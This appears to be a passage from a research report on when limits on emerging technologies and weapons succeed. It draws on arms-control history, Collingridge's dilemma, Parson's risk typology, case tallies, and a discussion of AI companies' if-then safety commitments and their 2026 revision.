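- it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians
- it is ineffective
- armies can do the same job in another way
- the ban is clear and narrow
- an earlier rule covers the same or a similar weapon
- the public is concerned
- enough of the states that matter are committed

The first two matter less than one might expect, because campaigners make these claims about nearly every weapon and governments can disagree about them in good faith. Crootof finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and had no substitute at the time. Blinding lasers were easier to give up because armies could still dazzle an enemy temporarily.

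Timing affects several of the eight factors, though it is not one of them. An earlier rule can help bring about a stronger one, unless the technology improves in the meantime, as it did between the balloon and the aeroplane. Crootof also criticises both sides of the debate about autonomous weapons for assuming that these weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human direction, did not yet exist. She argues that armed forces were already using some of them and had learned that they could do things no other weapon could.

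Scharre and Lamberth simplify these lists by asking whether states want a limit and whether they could keep one. The first, which they call desirability, depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states have kept them because they are much more useful. The second, feasibility, depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether rivals can check on one another, and how many states have to agree.

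The history of the submarine shows why it matters whether states obey a rule. Russia proposed banning submarines at a conference in 1899, when many delegates thought they would be useful only for defending coasts, but the conference rejected the ban. The law of the sea already required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. Germany mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines. In January 1917 Germany announced that it would sink ships without warning. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules after thousands of people had drowned, but they failed as the early proposal had, because states broke the rules again in the Second World War.

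Of the three accounts, Scharre and Lamberth's leaves the most room for timing. They call time the factor that "undergirds all the rest", because a weapon's value, its reputation and the ease of checking on it all change over time. They think early bans are easier in that armies do not yet depend on the weapon, but harder in that governments hesitate to give up something whose value they cannot judge.

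All three accounts rank military value at or near the top, but none measures it independently of what happened to the weapon. They disagree, for example, about how useful chemical weapons are. Crootof treats them as useful weapons that states banned anyway, while Watts thinks they never offered enough advantage to count as effective. Scharre and Lamberth take a middle position, that gas is useful because the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks and protective clothing, but that for most states the suffering and the fear of retaliation outweigh that advantage. When scholars disagree this much about a weapon with a century of history, it is too easy to infer from a successful ban that the weapon had little military value.

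### When rivals cannot check on each other

Some arms limits fail even though both sides would be better off with them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep paying for arms races when they could agree on the same balance of power and save the money. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because inspectors could catch cheating. It also has to explain why states so often refuse to let inspectors in.

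Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors see too much. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Inspections have to expose cheating without endangering the inspected state, and often no level of inspection does both.

In their model, an agreement can work without inspectors if cheating is likely enough to be discovered without them. Suppose a secret attempt to build a weapon costs a state 1, has a 10 per cent chance of success, and would bring the state 60 if it succeeded. The expected gain from the attempt is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. Suppose also that the agreement saves the two sides 10 by avoiding an arms race, and that the other side offers all of this as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapon, or if it fails but the other side detects it. If the chance of detecting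 a failed attempt is d, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9d) × 10. Ignoring the small discount for delay, this loss equals the expected gain of 5 when d is about 44 per cent, so a higher chance of detection makes cheating not worthwhile.

A rival that can detect 60 per cent of such attempts with spies and satellites therefore needs no inspectors. If it can detect only 20 per cent, it does need them, and the agreement depends on what else the inspectors would find out.

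This helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making civilian planes could soon switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain feared they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down. The objection about airliners that troubled the 1932 disarmament conference was partly that limits would be hard to check, a problem that had grown with civil aviation.

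Delay can also make it easier to check compliance with a limit. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles. In 1972, when the missiles were more entrenched, they agreed to stop building new launchers for long-range land-based missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count the silos.

Satellites could not reliably follow the smaller mobile missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but dropped the idea when their government realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. A sensor at a missile factory could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

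Cameron (2020) explains the Cold War agreements differently, arguing in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. If so, who held the weapons mattered as well as what the weapons were. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because an agreement between two dominant states needs few signatures and gives both a reason to keep others out.

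### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. It also reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes and lets states visit one another's installations there. No state had put a nuclear weapon into orbit when governments agreed to the treaty. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count it among the pre-emptive limits that have succeeded, along with bans on nuclear weapons on the seabed and on military bases in Antarctica.

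The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons and the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit both kept weapons out of a new domain before anyone could use them well there, but only the later ban lasted. Aircraft could soon reach cities far behind an enemy's lines, which no other weapon of the time could do. By 1967 the superpowers already had long-range missiles on land and in submarines, so a bomb in orbit would have added much less. It might also have endangered its owner, since weapons in space could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis.

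Besides value, the two cases differed in how many states had to agree. The 1907 balloon ban needed at least five air powers and did not get them, while in 1967 two states could settle most of the matter. Governments in 1967 also understood far better what they were giving up, because they had spent a decade building missiles that did the same job as weapons in orbit. The 1967 treaty came early for orbital weapons, but long-range missiles were already well established.

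Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on taking war into new places have worked only where the rule was clear and the military value was low. That supports the view that the kind of weapon matters most. But no country had to remove a weapon from orbit to comply with the Outer Space Treaty, and we can't know whether the superpowers would have accepted it if each had already had bombs in orbit and a military command to run them.

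### Biological weapons

The first stage of the ban on biological weapons, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibited using them in war when few states, if any, had them in significant numbers. It did not ban making or storing them, and many governments reserved the right to use them against a state that broke the rule. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, causing as many as 500,000 casualties by one estimate Watts cites. Most major military powers built up stocks during the Cold War.

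In May 1969 President Richard Nixon's administration began reviewing American policy on chemical and biological weapons. National Security Council staff admitted in an internal summary that the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited use, according to the National Security Archive. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and keep only defensive research. He called the weapons' effects "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable".

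The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It was arguably the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapon. By 1972 biological weapons had reached the middle stage, since one state had used them in war and several had stocks. Crootof notes that many people credit the treaty's success to the weapons' low value for powerful states, which had newer weapons to rely on. A country with nuclear weapons could give up biological ones and still threaten to destroy an attacker.

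The low value of biological weapons was probably necessary for the American decision to renounce them, but it was not the only reason. Public criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified, also put pressure on the government. The WMD Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

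The Soviet Union joined the convention too, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme and kept it going for about two decades. The convention had no inspections to expose the cheating, and inspections would have been hard to design because the equipment for making biological weapons also makes vaccines and other medicines. Two governments had judged the value of the same kind of weapon differently. If military value depends on who is judging, it is not the fixed property of a technology that the simplest version of this view requires.

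### Risks outside war

Most technologies are not weapons, and their makers answer more to regulators than to the military. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson uses his two tests, knowledge and capacity for control, to sort the risks of these technologies into three types that governments have managed fairly well and three they have managed badly.

| Type of risk | Record | Knowledge | Capacity to control | Examples |
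|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar harm | Good | Scientists already understand the pollutants or materials | Existing laws and methods apply | Exhaust from a new kind of engine |
| Complex systems that rarely fail badly | Good | Disasters are hard to predict, but operators learn from small failures | A few skilled organisations run the systems, and nearly everyone wants them strictly controlled | Nuclear power, airlines |
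| Catastrophe from scientific research | Good, or lucky | Experts cannot agree whether the danger is real | Public funders can stop the work, and the researchers know one another | Recombinant DNA, particle accelerators |
| Newly discovered kind of harm | Poor | Scientists dispute the discovery at first | An industry already exists and resists | Smog, CFCs |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Poor | Nobody can foresee all the uses | Users are scattered, and controls may restrict their freedom | Smartphones, genetic enhancement |
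| Loosely defined technology | Poor | One name covers many different activities | Rules catch the wrong things or are easy to evade | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology |

Parson considers the safety record of nuclear power a remarkable success, which makes it an awkward example for Collingridge, who thought it showed his dilemma most clearly. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed the American public to so little radiation that no deaths are projected. Chernobyl was far worse and is expected to cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, but pollution from American coal power stations was killing an estimated 13,200 people a year in 2010. Parson adds that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that radioactive waste and the theft of material for weapons remain serious problems.

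Parson expects a newly discovered kind of harm to cause more difficulty and delay than a new technology does. The history of leaded petrol fits this well. Officials acted within days when lead, a known poison, killed factory workers, but they took decades to act on the less familiar harm from exhaust fumes.

In 2016, Parson put AI in the last of his six groups. He saw a danger that people would argue about a single name while the risks lay in many different activities. Scharre and Lamberth make the same point about arms control, where "no AI" is much less clear than "no gas". They also note that states once limited particular products of industrial chemistry and engineering, such as exploding bullets, without having to define or ban industry as a whole.

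However, a risk can move from one group to another. Ozone loss from CFCs was a newly discovered harm in 1974, but a chemist assessing a similar compound today would know to look for it. A difficult type of risk can therefore become an easier one over time, although usually someone has to do the research.

### Does timing change a weapon's value?

Supporters of early warning can reasonably reply that military value depends partly on time, because armies discover what a weapon can do by using it and then come to depend on it. *Banning Autonomous Killing* (O'Connell) and *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) both argue that autonomous weapons become harder to control as their use spreads, much as Collingridge argued about technology in general. If this is right, a ban that fails because a weapon is too valuable may have failed because it came too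 late.

The reply combines two processes, discovery and dependence, which do not always have the same effect. Governments may discover that a weapon is more useful than they expected, or less. Aircraft and submarines proved far more useful than most delegates at The Hague expected. But gas fell short of Germany's hopes in 1915, and the United States gave up biological weapons after more than twenty years of work on them. Waiting helped with gas and biological weapons because governments learned from experience that their hopes had been too high.

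Dependence on a weapon makes it harder to limit, but that dependence can end when the weapon is no longer needed, as happened in Japan. Firearms spread quickly there in the sixteenth century, and tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After 1603 the Tokugawa family ruled a unified country and the long civil wars ended. The government moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them whether or not they made guns, and ordered very few. Over the next two centuries they produced 250 to 300 small guns every other year, for a country with about half a million samurai.

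Japan never formally outlawed guns, and the samurai's attachment to the sword helped guns fall out of use. The new rulers also had no foreign rival near enough to make them keep using guns. That changed in 1853, when American warships arrived with cannon that fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal guns fired only six- or eight-pound shot. By the end of the century Japan had a modern military. Guns had lost most of their value after decades of heavy use and regained it after two centuries of neglect, both times because the threat had changed. Landmines have returned to Russia's neighbours for the same reason.

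How much states already rely on a technology therefore seems to matter less than how much they need it. States will give up a weapon of little use at almost any stage, but they will keep one they think they need to survive, however early the warning comes. The timing of a warning should matter most for technologies that governments would miss but could replace. After a few years of training, spending and lobbying, governments could refuse limits on these technologies that they would have accepted earlier.

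It is hard to tell early on which technologies those are. Many delegates who rejected a ban on submarines in 1899 thought they were keeping a weapon for defending harbours. Within twenty years, submarines were sinking merchant ships far from shore.

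## Collingridge's answer: keep technologies easy to change

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, so that nobody has to predict them. He did not expect better forecasting to reveal early on how a technology would turn out, and he did not want governments to ban technologies early as a precaution.

Collingridge drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists cannot prove a theory true but can make progress by finding errors. Collingridge thought that people likewise cannot prove a decision right but can make better decisions by finding errors. Croy explains that Collingridge rejected methods that weigh each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average result.

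If Collingridge was right, someone who suspects early on that a technology is harmful but cannot prove it could ask for less than a ban. They could ask a government to build smaller plants, or to keep an alternative in production. Weaker evidence would be enough to justify these requests than to justify a ban, though meeting them still requires some sacrifice.

### What flexibility costs

Keeping options open means supporting several technologies that do the same job, so that people can switch if one goes wrong. Manufacturers then make fewer of each and lose some of the savings from long production runs and experience. These savings are the increasing returns that entrench a leading technology, so a society that wants to avoid entrenchment has to give some of them up. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge's approach gives governments a reason not to use subsidies and tax breaks to back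 a single technology.

Options with low fixed costs often cost more to run. A gas-fired power station is much cheaper to build than a reactor, but its owner has to buy fuel for as long as it runs. Small units lose the economies of scale that make one large turbine cheaper than ten small ones. Short response times require equipment that manufacturers can deliver quickly, which usually rules out a huge plant designed for a single site.

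Collingridge also wanted technologies that tolerate error, meaning that a wrong choice leaves people only slightly worse off than the right one. An electricity network with spare power stations can still meet demand when the forecast is wrong, but customers pay for stations that stand idle most of the time.

Monitoring and criticism take money and time but sacrifice few economies of scale. Collingridge wanted people to keep looking for a decision's harmful effects for as long as debate was possible, even after the technology was entrenched. He expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a policy. The danger came when one side had most of the money and the facts, as with Kehoe.

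Collingridge admitted that flexibility is generally expensive. Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor the air pollution from cars, because people had neither the instruments nor a reason to look. The mistakes that flexibility would make easier to correct might also turn out to be trivial. And when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure, a faster and less flexible approach may be more reasonable.

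Croy therefore proposes a weaker rule, that developers should always be working on some correctable options. In 1996 he applied it to teaching software. Programs that advise teachers are easier to correct than programs that replace them, because a teacher can sometimes learn from a single case and change course.

### One reactor or thirty small plants

Suppose power stations supplying 3,000 megawatts will close in ten years. Planners could replace them with one large nuclear station, which takes ten years to build and costs £30 billion, spent evenly over that time. Or they could order thirty small plants of 100 megawatts, which take two years to build and cost £1.3 billion each, or 30 per cent more per megawatt. The planners expect to need all 3,000 megawatts but may later learn that they need only 1,200.

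| What happens | Total cost if planners chose the large station (£ billion) | Total cost if they chose small plants (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 30 | 39 |
| Planners discover the error after 3 years | 24.6 | 15.6 |
| Planners discover the error after 8 years | 30 | 15.6 |

Planners who chose small plants do not have to order any until the eighth year, so whether they discover the error after three years or eight, they order twelve. Planners who chose the large station have spent £9 billion after three years, and their cheapest remedy is to abandon it and buy twelve small plants. After eight years they have spent £24 billion. Finishing the station would cost another £6 billion, while twelve small plants would cost £15.6 billion, so they finish a station more than twice as large as they need. Finishing becomes the cheaper option shortly before the end of the fifth year,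 and from then on even planners with no stake in the project would choose it.

Flexibility costs £9 billion if the forecast is right and saves £14.4 billion if the error emerges late. If those are the only two possibilities, the small plants are cheaper on average when the chance of error is above about 38 per cent. This illustrates Croy's objection, because Collingridge thought nobody could know such a probability. Collingridge's defenders could answer that the small plants still limit planners' largest possible loss from choosing wrongly, but that is true only if the plants' extra cost is low enough. If small plants cost 50 per cent more than the large station for the same capacity, flexibility costs £15 billion when the forecast is right and saves only £12 billion when it is wrong.

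Britain's Hinkley Point C shows that the large station in this example is not unusually slow or expensive. Its backers made the final decision to build in 2016. According to Reid, in *Nuclear's Timing Issue*, it will start producing electricity after 2030, at least five years late, and will probably cost well over £40 billion. *Reversing scorched earth policies in the electricity sector* calculates that the station's price contract commits electricity users to paying about £3.3 billion a year, at a price far above the 2025–26 market average.

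The example leaves out fuel, interest and the sale of surplus power. It also assumes that small plants can do the same job as a reactor, which is doubtful if they are wind and solar farms. Merrifield (2020), arguing for nuclear power in testimony to Congress, cited a finding by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers that costs rise rapidly as emissions limits approach zero if there are no low-carbon plants that can run at any time. LSE Business Review's *The promise, peril and pragmatism of Britain's nuclear renaissance* (2025) suggests that batteries and flexible demand might eventually provide the same reliability without nuclear power's long lead times.

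Developers of small modular reactors hope to recover some of the economies of scale lost by building smaller units by making standard ones in factories. Small units can also be harder to supervise than the few large plants whose safety record Parson praises in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Dividing a dangerous technology into many units may therefore make it harder to prevent an accident, even if it makes a bad investment easier to reverse.

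### Who gets to correct the mistake?

The planners in this example wanted only to save money, but real planners have other interests. Some critics accused Collingridge of treating technology as something separate from society. He replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling find this reply somewhat defensive. They stress the connection between inflexible technologies and the closed dealings through which policymakers and large firms promote them. This makes Collingridge's advice harder to apply, because a government may favour a large station precisely for the central control it gives over the electricity supply.

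Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge for saying little about who should take part in decisions. He adopted the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea that policy should change in small steps, with the affected groups adjusting to one another. But he did not explain how to identify those groups before a technology is in use, or how to give the weaker ones real influence. He did want public debate to continue after the decision, so that people who discovered the harm later could still object, which partly answers the criticism. Genus and Stirling think more recent approaches to governing innovation have had difficulty with the same problem.

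Collingridge wanted each interest group to have a veto, but a veto could protect an entrenched technology. If every interested party had held one over leaded petrol in 1973, Ethyl could have stopped the phase-down. A veto is most useful to the public before a technology has an industry behind it, but at that stage many of the people the technology will harm do not yet know they have a reason to use their veto.

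Small steps may also be too slow for an urgent problem such as climate change. Genus and Stirling reply that many small changes can add up to a transformation, but they concede that the tension remains.

### Rules that wait for a danger sign

Another way to act early without knowing the harm is to agree on a rule that takes effect only when a stated danger sign appears. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have tried this with "if-then commitments". If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model until they are.

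Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first set of these commitments in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. One danger sign was a model's ability to help someone make biological weapons. The safeguards included measures against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

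If-then commitments seem to avoid Collingridge's dilemma because a company can agree to them while they require little of it, and they take effect once there is evidence of danger. They can also attract people who disagree about the risk, since someone who thinks that evidence will never appear does not expect to have to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hoped that this wide agreement would lead to regulation.

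The first stage worked fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping with chemical and biological weapons, so it introduced the stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and conversations. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something like the policy. He is not a neutral judge, since he joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the policy's revision.

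On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also began publishing safety goals that it described as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, which meant that the company could not rule out danger, but this did not prove that the danger was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
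- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the next set of requirements alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The prospect of a pause also distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain that declaring that it had crossed a threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He thought the company could be ready in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

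Unclear evidence of danger caused less trouble in 2025 because Anthropic could afford to adopt the safeguards without proof that they were necessary. A company is much less likely to stop work for years on similar evidence. If-then commitments postpone the cost of control, and reduce it only if developers use the time to make safeguards cheaper. Meanwhile, a pause becomes more expensive as the business grows.

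Critics of the change argued that Anthropic had never really been bound. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The critic also said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Others said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the commitments to work through government policy, and that his writing on them had generally discussed escape clauses. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

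Anthropic's policy had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace how it widened, from an "extreme emergency" in the first version to any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The 1907 ban on bombing from balloons had a similar weakness. In both cases the parties accepted a limit early but would not keep to it while a rival ignored it.

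In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures. Neither applies to a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic was worried about.

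Whether a pause would have worked as a warning is also disputed. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that could have prompted collective action, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk while the company carries on will not get the same reaction. Karnofsky thinks the evidence is so ambiguous that most people would have seen a pause as crying wolf. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

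The episode is strong evidence against relying on voluntary if-then commitments, because the company that would have to pause also judged whether the danger sign had appeared and could rewrite the rule. A law could fix both problems, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA by making its guidelines a condition of funding. But a law would not make the tests clearer, and a national law would leave foreign competitors free to continue.

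### Resilience instead of early restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, put more weight on preparing for the harm AI might do than on restricting it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. Researchers may invent a new method quickly, but companies must then turn it into products, and other organisations must adopt those products and adapt to them.

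Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. A resilient society can withstand harm and recover from it. Repairing insecure software faster, for example, would help against hackers whether or not they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, with likely harms such as inequality.

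Like Collingridge, advocates of resilience expect people to make mistakes and want to keep those mistakes survivable. Collingridge would choose a technology that is easy to change, while they would help society cope with one that it may not be able to change. Resilience makes the timing of a warning less important because governments can pay for it at any stage and AI companies have little reason to oppose it. The companies lose little, for example, when a hospital improves its computer security.

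Resilience is a weaker answer if AI changes faster than institutions can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable, but they present slow change only as the median outcome. Catastrophic risks may lie in the less likely outcomes. Anyone who thinks a single AI failure could be irreversible will not accept resilience as a substitute for limits, because resilience depends on being able to recover.

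## What collections of past cases show about timing

Every position on timing has cases in its favour. Blinding lasers can be cited in support of early warning, leaded petrol in support of waiting, and the balloon ban as evidence that early warnings achieve little. A fairer test is to take many cases and count how often limits succeeded at each stage. Three collections of past cases allow a rough version of this test, although their purpose was mainly to examine why limits succeed, or whether anyone ever gives up a tempting technology.

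### The three collections

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, by Scharre and Lamberth, ends with a table of attempts to limit weapons. Scharre first compiled the table for his doctoral thesis. It runs from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Each entry lists the date, the type of rule, the motive and whether the attempt succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth call an attempt successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, and they allow for partial success and for agreements that later collapsed. Thirty-seven entries date from 1868 or later.

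Scharre and Lamberth's collection covers a small share of arms control agreements. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The difference between the two collections is smaller than it looks, because Vaynman includes terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, and some of Scharre and Lamberth's entries combine several treaties.

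Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology. He rates the strength of the restraint in each, but calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more investigation. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal blog Verfassungsblog, describes some of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. A bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun.

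The third collection comes from AI Impacts, a research group. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three they have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It also names about a dozen they haven't investigated.

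Scharre and Lamberth included both successes and failures, while Maas and AI Impacts collected only cases in which someone held back. The lists from Maas and AI Impacts can show that restraint happens and suggest why, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because they leave out failures.

### Limits on weapons, sorted by stage

Scharre and Lamberth did not sort their entries by stage, so this report does, keeping their verdicts. An entry that covers several years is dated by the first year in which states dealt with that weapon. Weapons that states deploy without firing, such as nuclear missiles, count as in use once deployed; testing alone is not enough. A ban on weapons in a particular place counts as early if nobody had yet put such weapons there. Two of the 37 entries, on poison and on weapons that cause needless injury, restated old customs and have no clear stage, which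 leaves 35.

| Stage when the limit came | Successful | Partly successful, or only for a time | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use (12) | 9: weapons in Antarctica (1959), weapons of mass destruction in space (1967), weapons on the Moon (1967), nuclear-free zones (1967), nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971), anti-satellite weapons (1970s), neutron bombs (1970s), fragments X-rays cannot detect (1980), blinding lasers (1995) | 1: bombs from balloons (1899) | 2: gas shells (1899), bombing undefended towns (1907) |
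| In use but not widely (7) | 4: expanding bullets (1899), sawback bayonets (First World War), biological weapons (1972), environmental warfare (1976) | 2: explosive bullets (1868), missile defences (1972) | 1: proposed submarine ban (1899) |
| After wide use (16) | 8: use of gas and germs (1925), nuclear tests (1963), spread of nuclear weapons (1970), numbers of nuclear weapons (1972), exports for chemical and biological weapons (1985), chemical weapons (1993), landmine ban (1997), cluster munitions (2008) | 6: size of navies (1922), incendiary weapons (1980), missile exports (1987), intermediate-range missiles (1987), conventional forces in Europe (1991), conventional arms exports (1996) | 2: rules for submarines (1930), rules for landmines (1980) |

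Limits succeeded in 75 per cent of cases where the technology was not yet in use, 57 per cent where it was in early use and 50 per cent where it was already in wide use. Supporters of early warning would expect this pattern.

The gap between the first and last groups could easily be luck. Together they contain 28 entries, 17 of them successes. If those successes were distributed at random, the first group would get nine or more about 17 per cent of the time. The entries are also not independent. The bans on weapons of mass destruction in space and on weapons on the Moon come from the same treaty, and Scharre and Lamberth think the landmine ban probably helped bring about the ban on cluster munitions.

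### How much depends on the sorting

Five of the nine early successes kept weapons out of a place: Antarctica, space, the Moon, the seabed and the nuclear-free zones. In most of these cases the weapons were already well established elsewhere. If we leave out all five, the early success rate falls to four out of seven, or 57 per cent. If we instead count them as late, which is reasonable because nuclear weapons were in wide service by then, the late success rate rises to 13 out of 21, or 62 per cent, and overtakes the early rate.

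The two early limits on bombing arguably came after first use, because Austria had dropped explosives on Venice from balloons in 1849. Moving both from the early group to the middle group would instead raise the early success rate to nine out of ten.

Several other entries are doubtful:

- The 1925 protocol covered gas, which armies had used on a huge scale, and germ weapons, which they had hardly used at all.
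- The 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came late for the five countries it allowed to keep them, but early for members that had none.
- Scharre and Lamberth present the ban on environmental warfare as a response to future technology, but Verfassungsblog's essay credits treaties with ending weather-control programmes from the Vietnam War.
- The first use of blinding lasers may have come before the ban, in the Iran–Iraq war.
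- The entry on banning submarines covers the attempts of both 1899 and 1921–22. Both failed, so splitting it would add a failure to the late group.

Some of the verdicts are also debatable. No treaty prohibited deploying neutron bombs, which kill people while leaving buildings largely intact. The United States planned to send them to Europe in the late 1970s but halted the plan after public protests. France and China later tested them, but no country has openly set out to build large numbers. This can fairly be called a success because the weapon did not spread. The ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect is a much weaker success, because such fragments would not have made a weapon more useful. Scharre and Lamberth judged the landmine ban before five of Russia's neighbours left it.

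The date of a limit seems to matter more than the stage the weapon had reached. Among limits set at the early stage, all three from before the First World War failed or lapsed, and all nine from 1959 onwards succeeded. Across all three stages, 3 of the 10 limits from before 1945 succeeded, compared with 18 of the 25 later ones. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the Cold War record to agreement being easier with only two great powers. Also, no world war has tested the later limits.

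Early limits still do better when we compare only those from after 1945. All nine early ones succeeded, compared with seven of the thirteen late ones. This is the most favourable evidence in the table for early warning. But five of the nine are the bans on weapons in particular places, and two of the other four, on lasers and undetectable fragments, took little away from any army.

The kind of rule also matters. Scharre and Lamberth class three of the limits, those on submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons, as regulating how states may use a weapon. All three came late, and none was a clear success. Without them, the late success rate is 8 out of 13, or 62 per cent. Simply excluding them would be wrong, though, because delay may itself have weakened the rules. Governments may have settled for partial rules because their armed forces already relied on these weapons.

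### Failures that nobody recorded

A warning appears in a table of arms control only after someone has raised it with governments and, usually, governments have negotiated over it. Scharre and Lamberth include the attempts to ban submarines, which never produced a treaty in force. But they have no separate entries for most attempts that ended without an agreement, such as the 1923 rules on air warfare and the disarmament conference of 1932–34. Warnings that never reached a conference are even less likely to appear.

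These omissions could hide a large difference between early and late warnings. Suppose the 12 early limits came from 100 early warnings and the 16 late limits from 40 late warnings. Early limits would still have a higher success rate, at 75 per cent compared with 50 per cent for late ones. But only 9 per cent of early warnings would have led to a successful limit, compared with 20 per cent of late warnings. Nobody knows how many warnings there really were. Early warnings may well be more likely to be missing from these collections, because officials can ignore a danger that has no victims, as they did with mirror life in 1992.

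Maas worries about a gap in the opposite direction. He argues that people remember dangerous weapons and broken treaties, while weapons that nobody built get little attention. Historians may also assume that those weapons would never have worked. He concludes that restraint is more common than most people think. This is plausible, and his 160 candidates are enough to refute the claim that states build every promising weapon. But estimating how common restraint is would also require a matching count of the technologies that people went ahead with.

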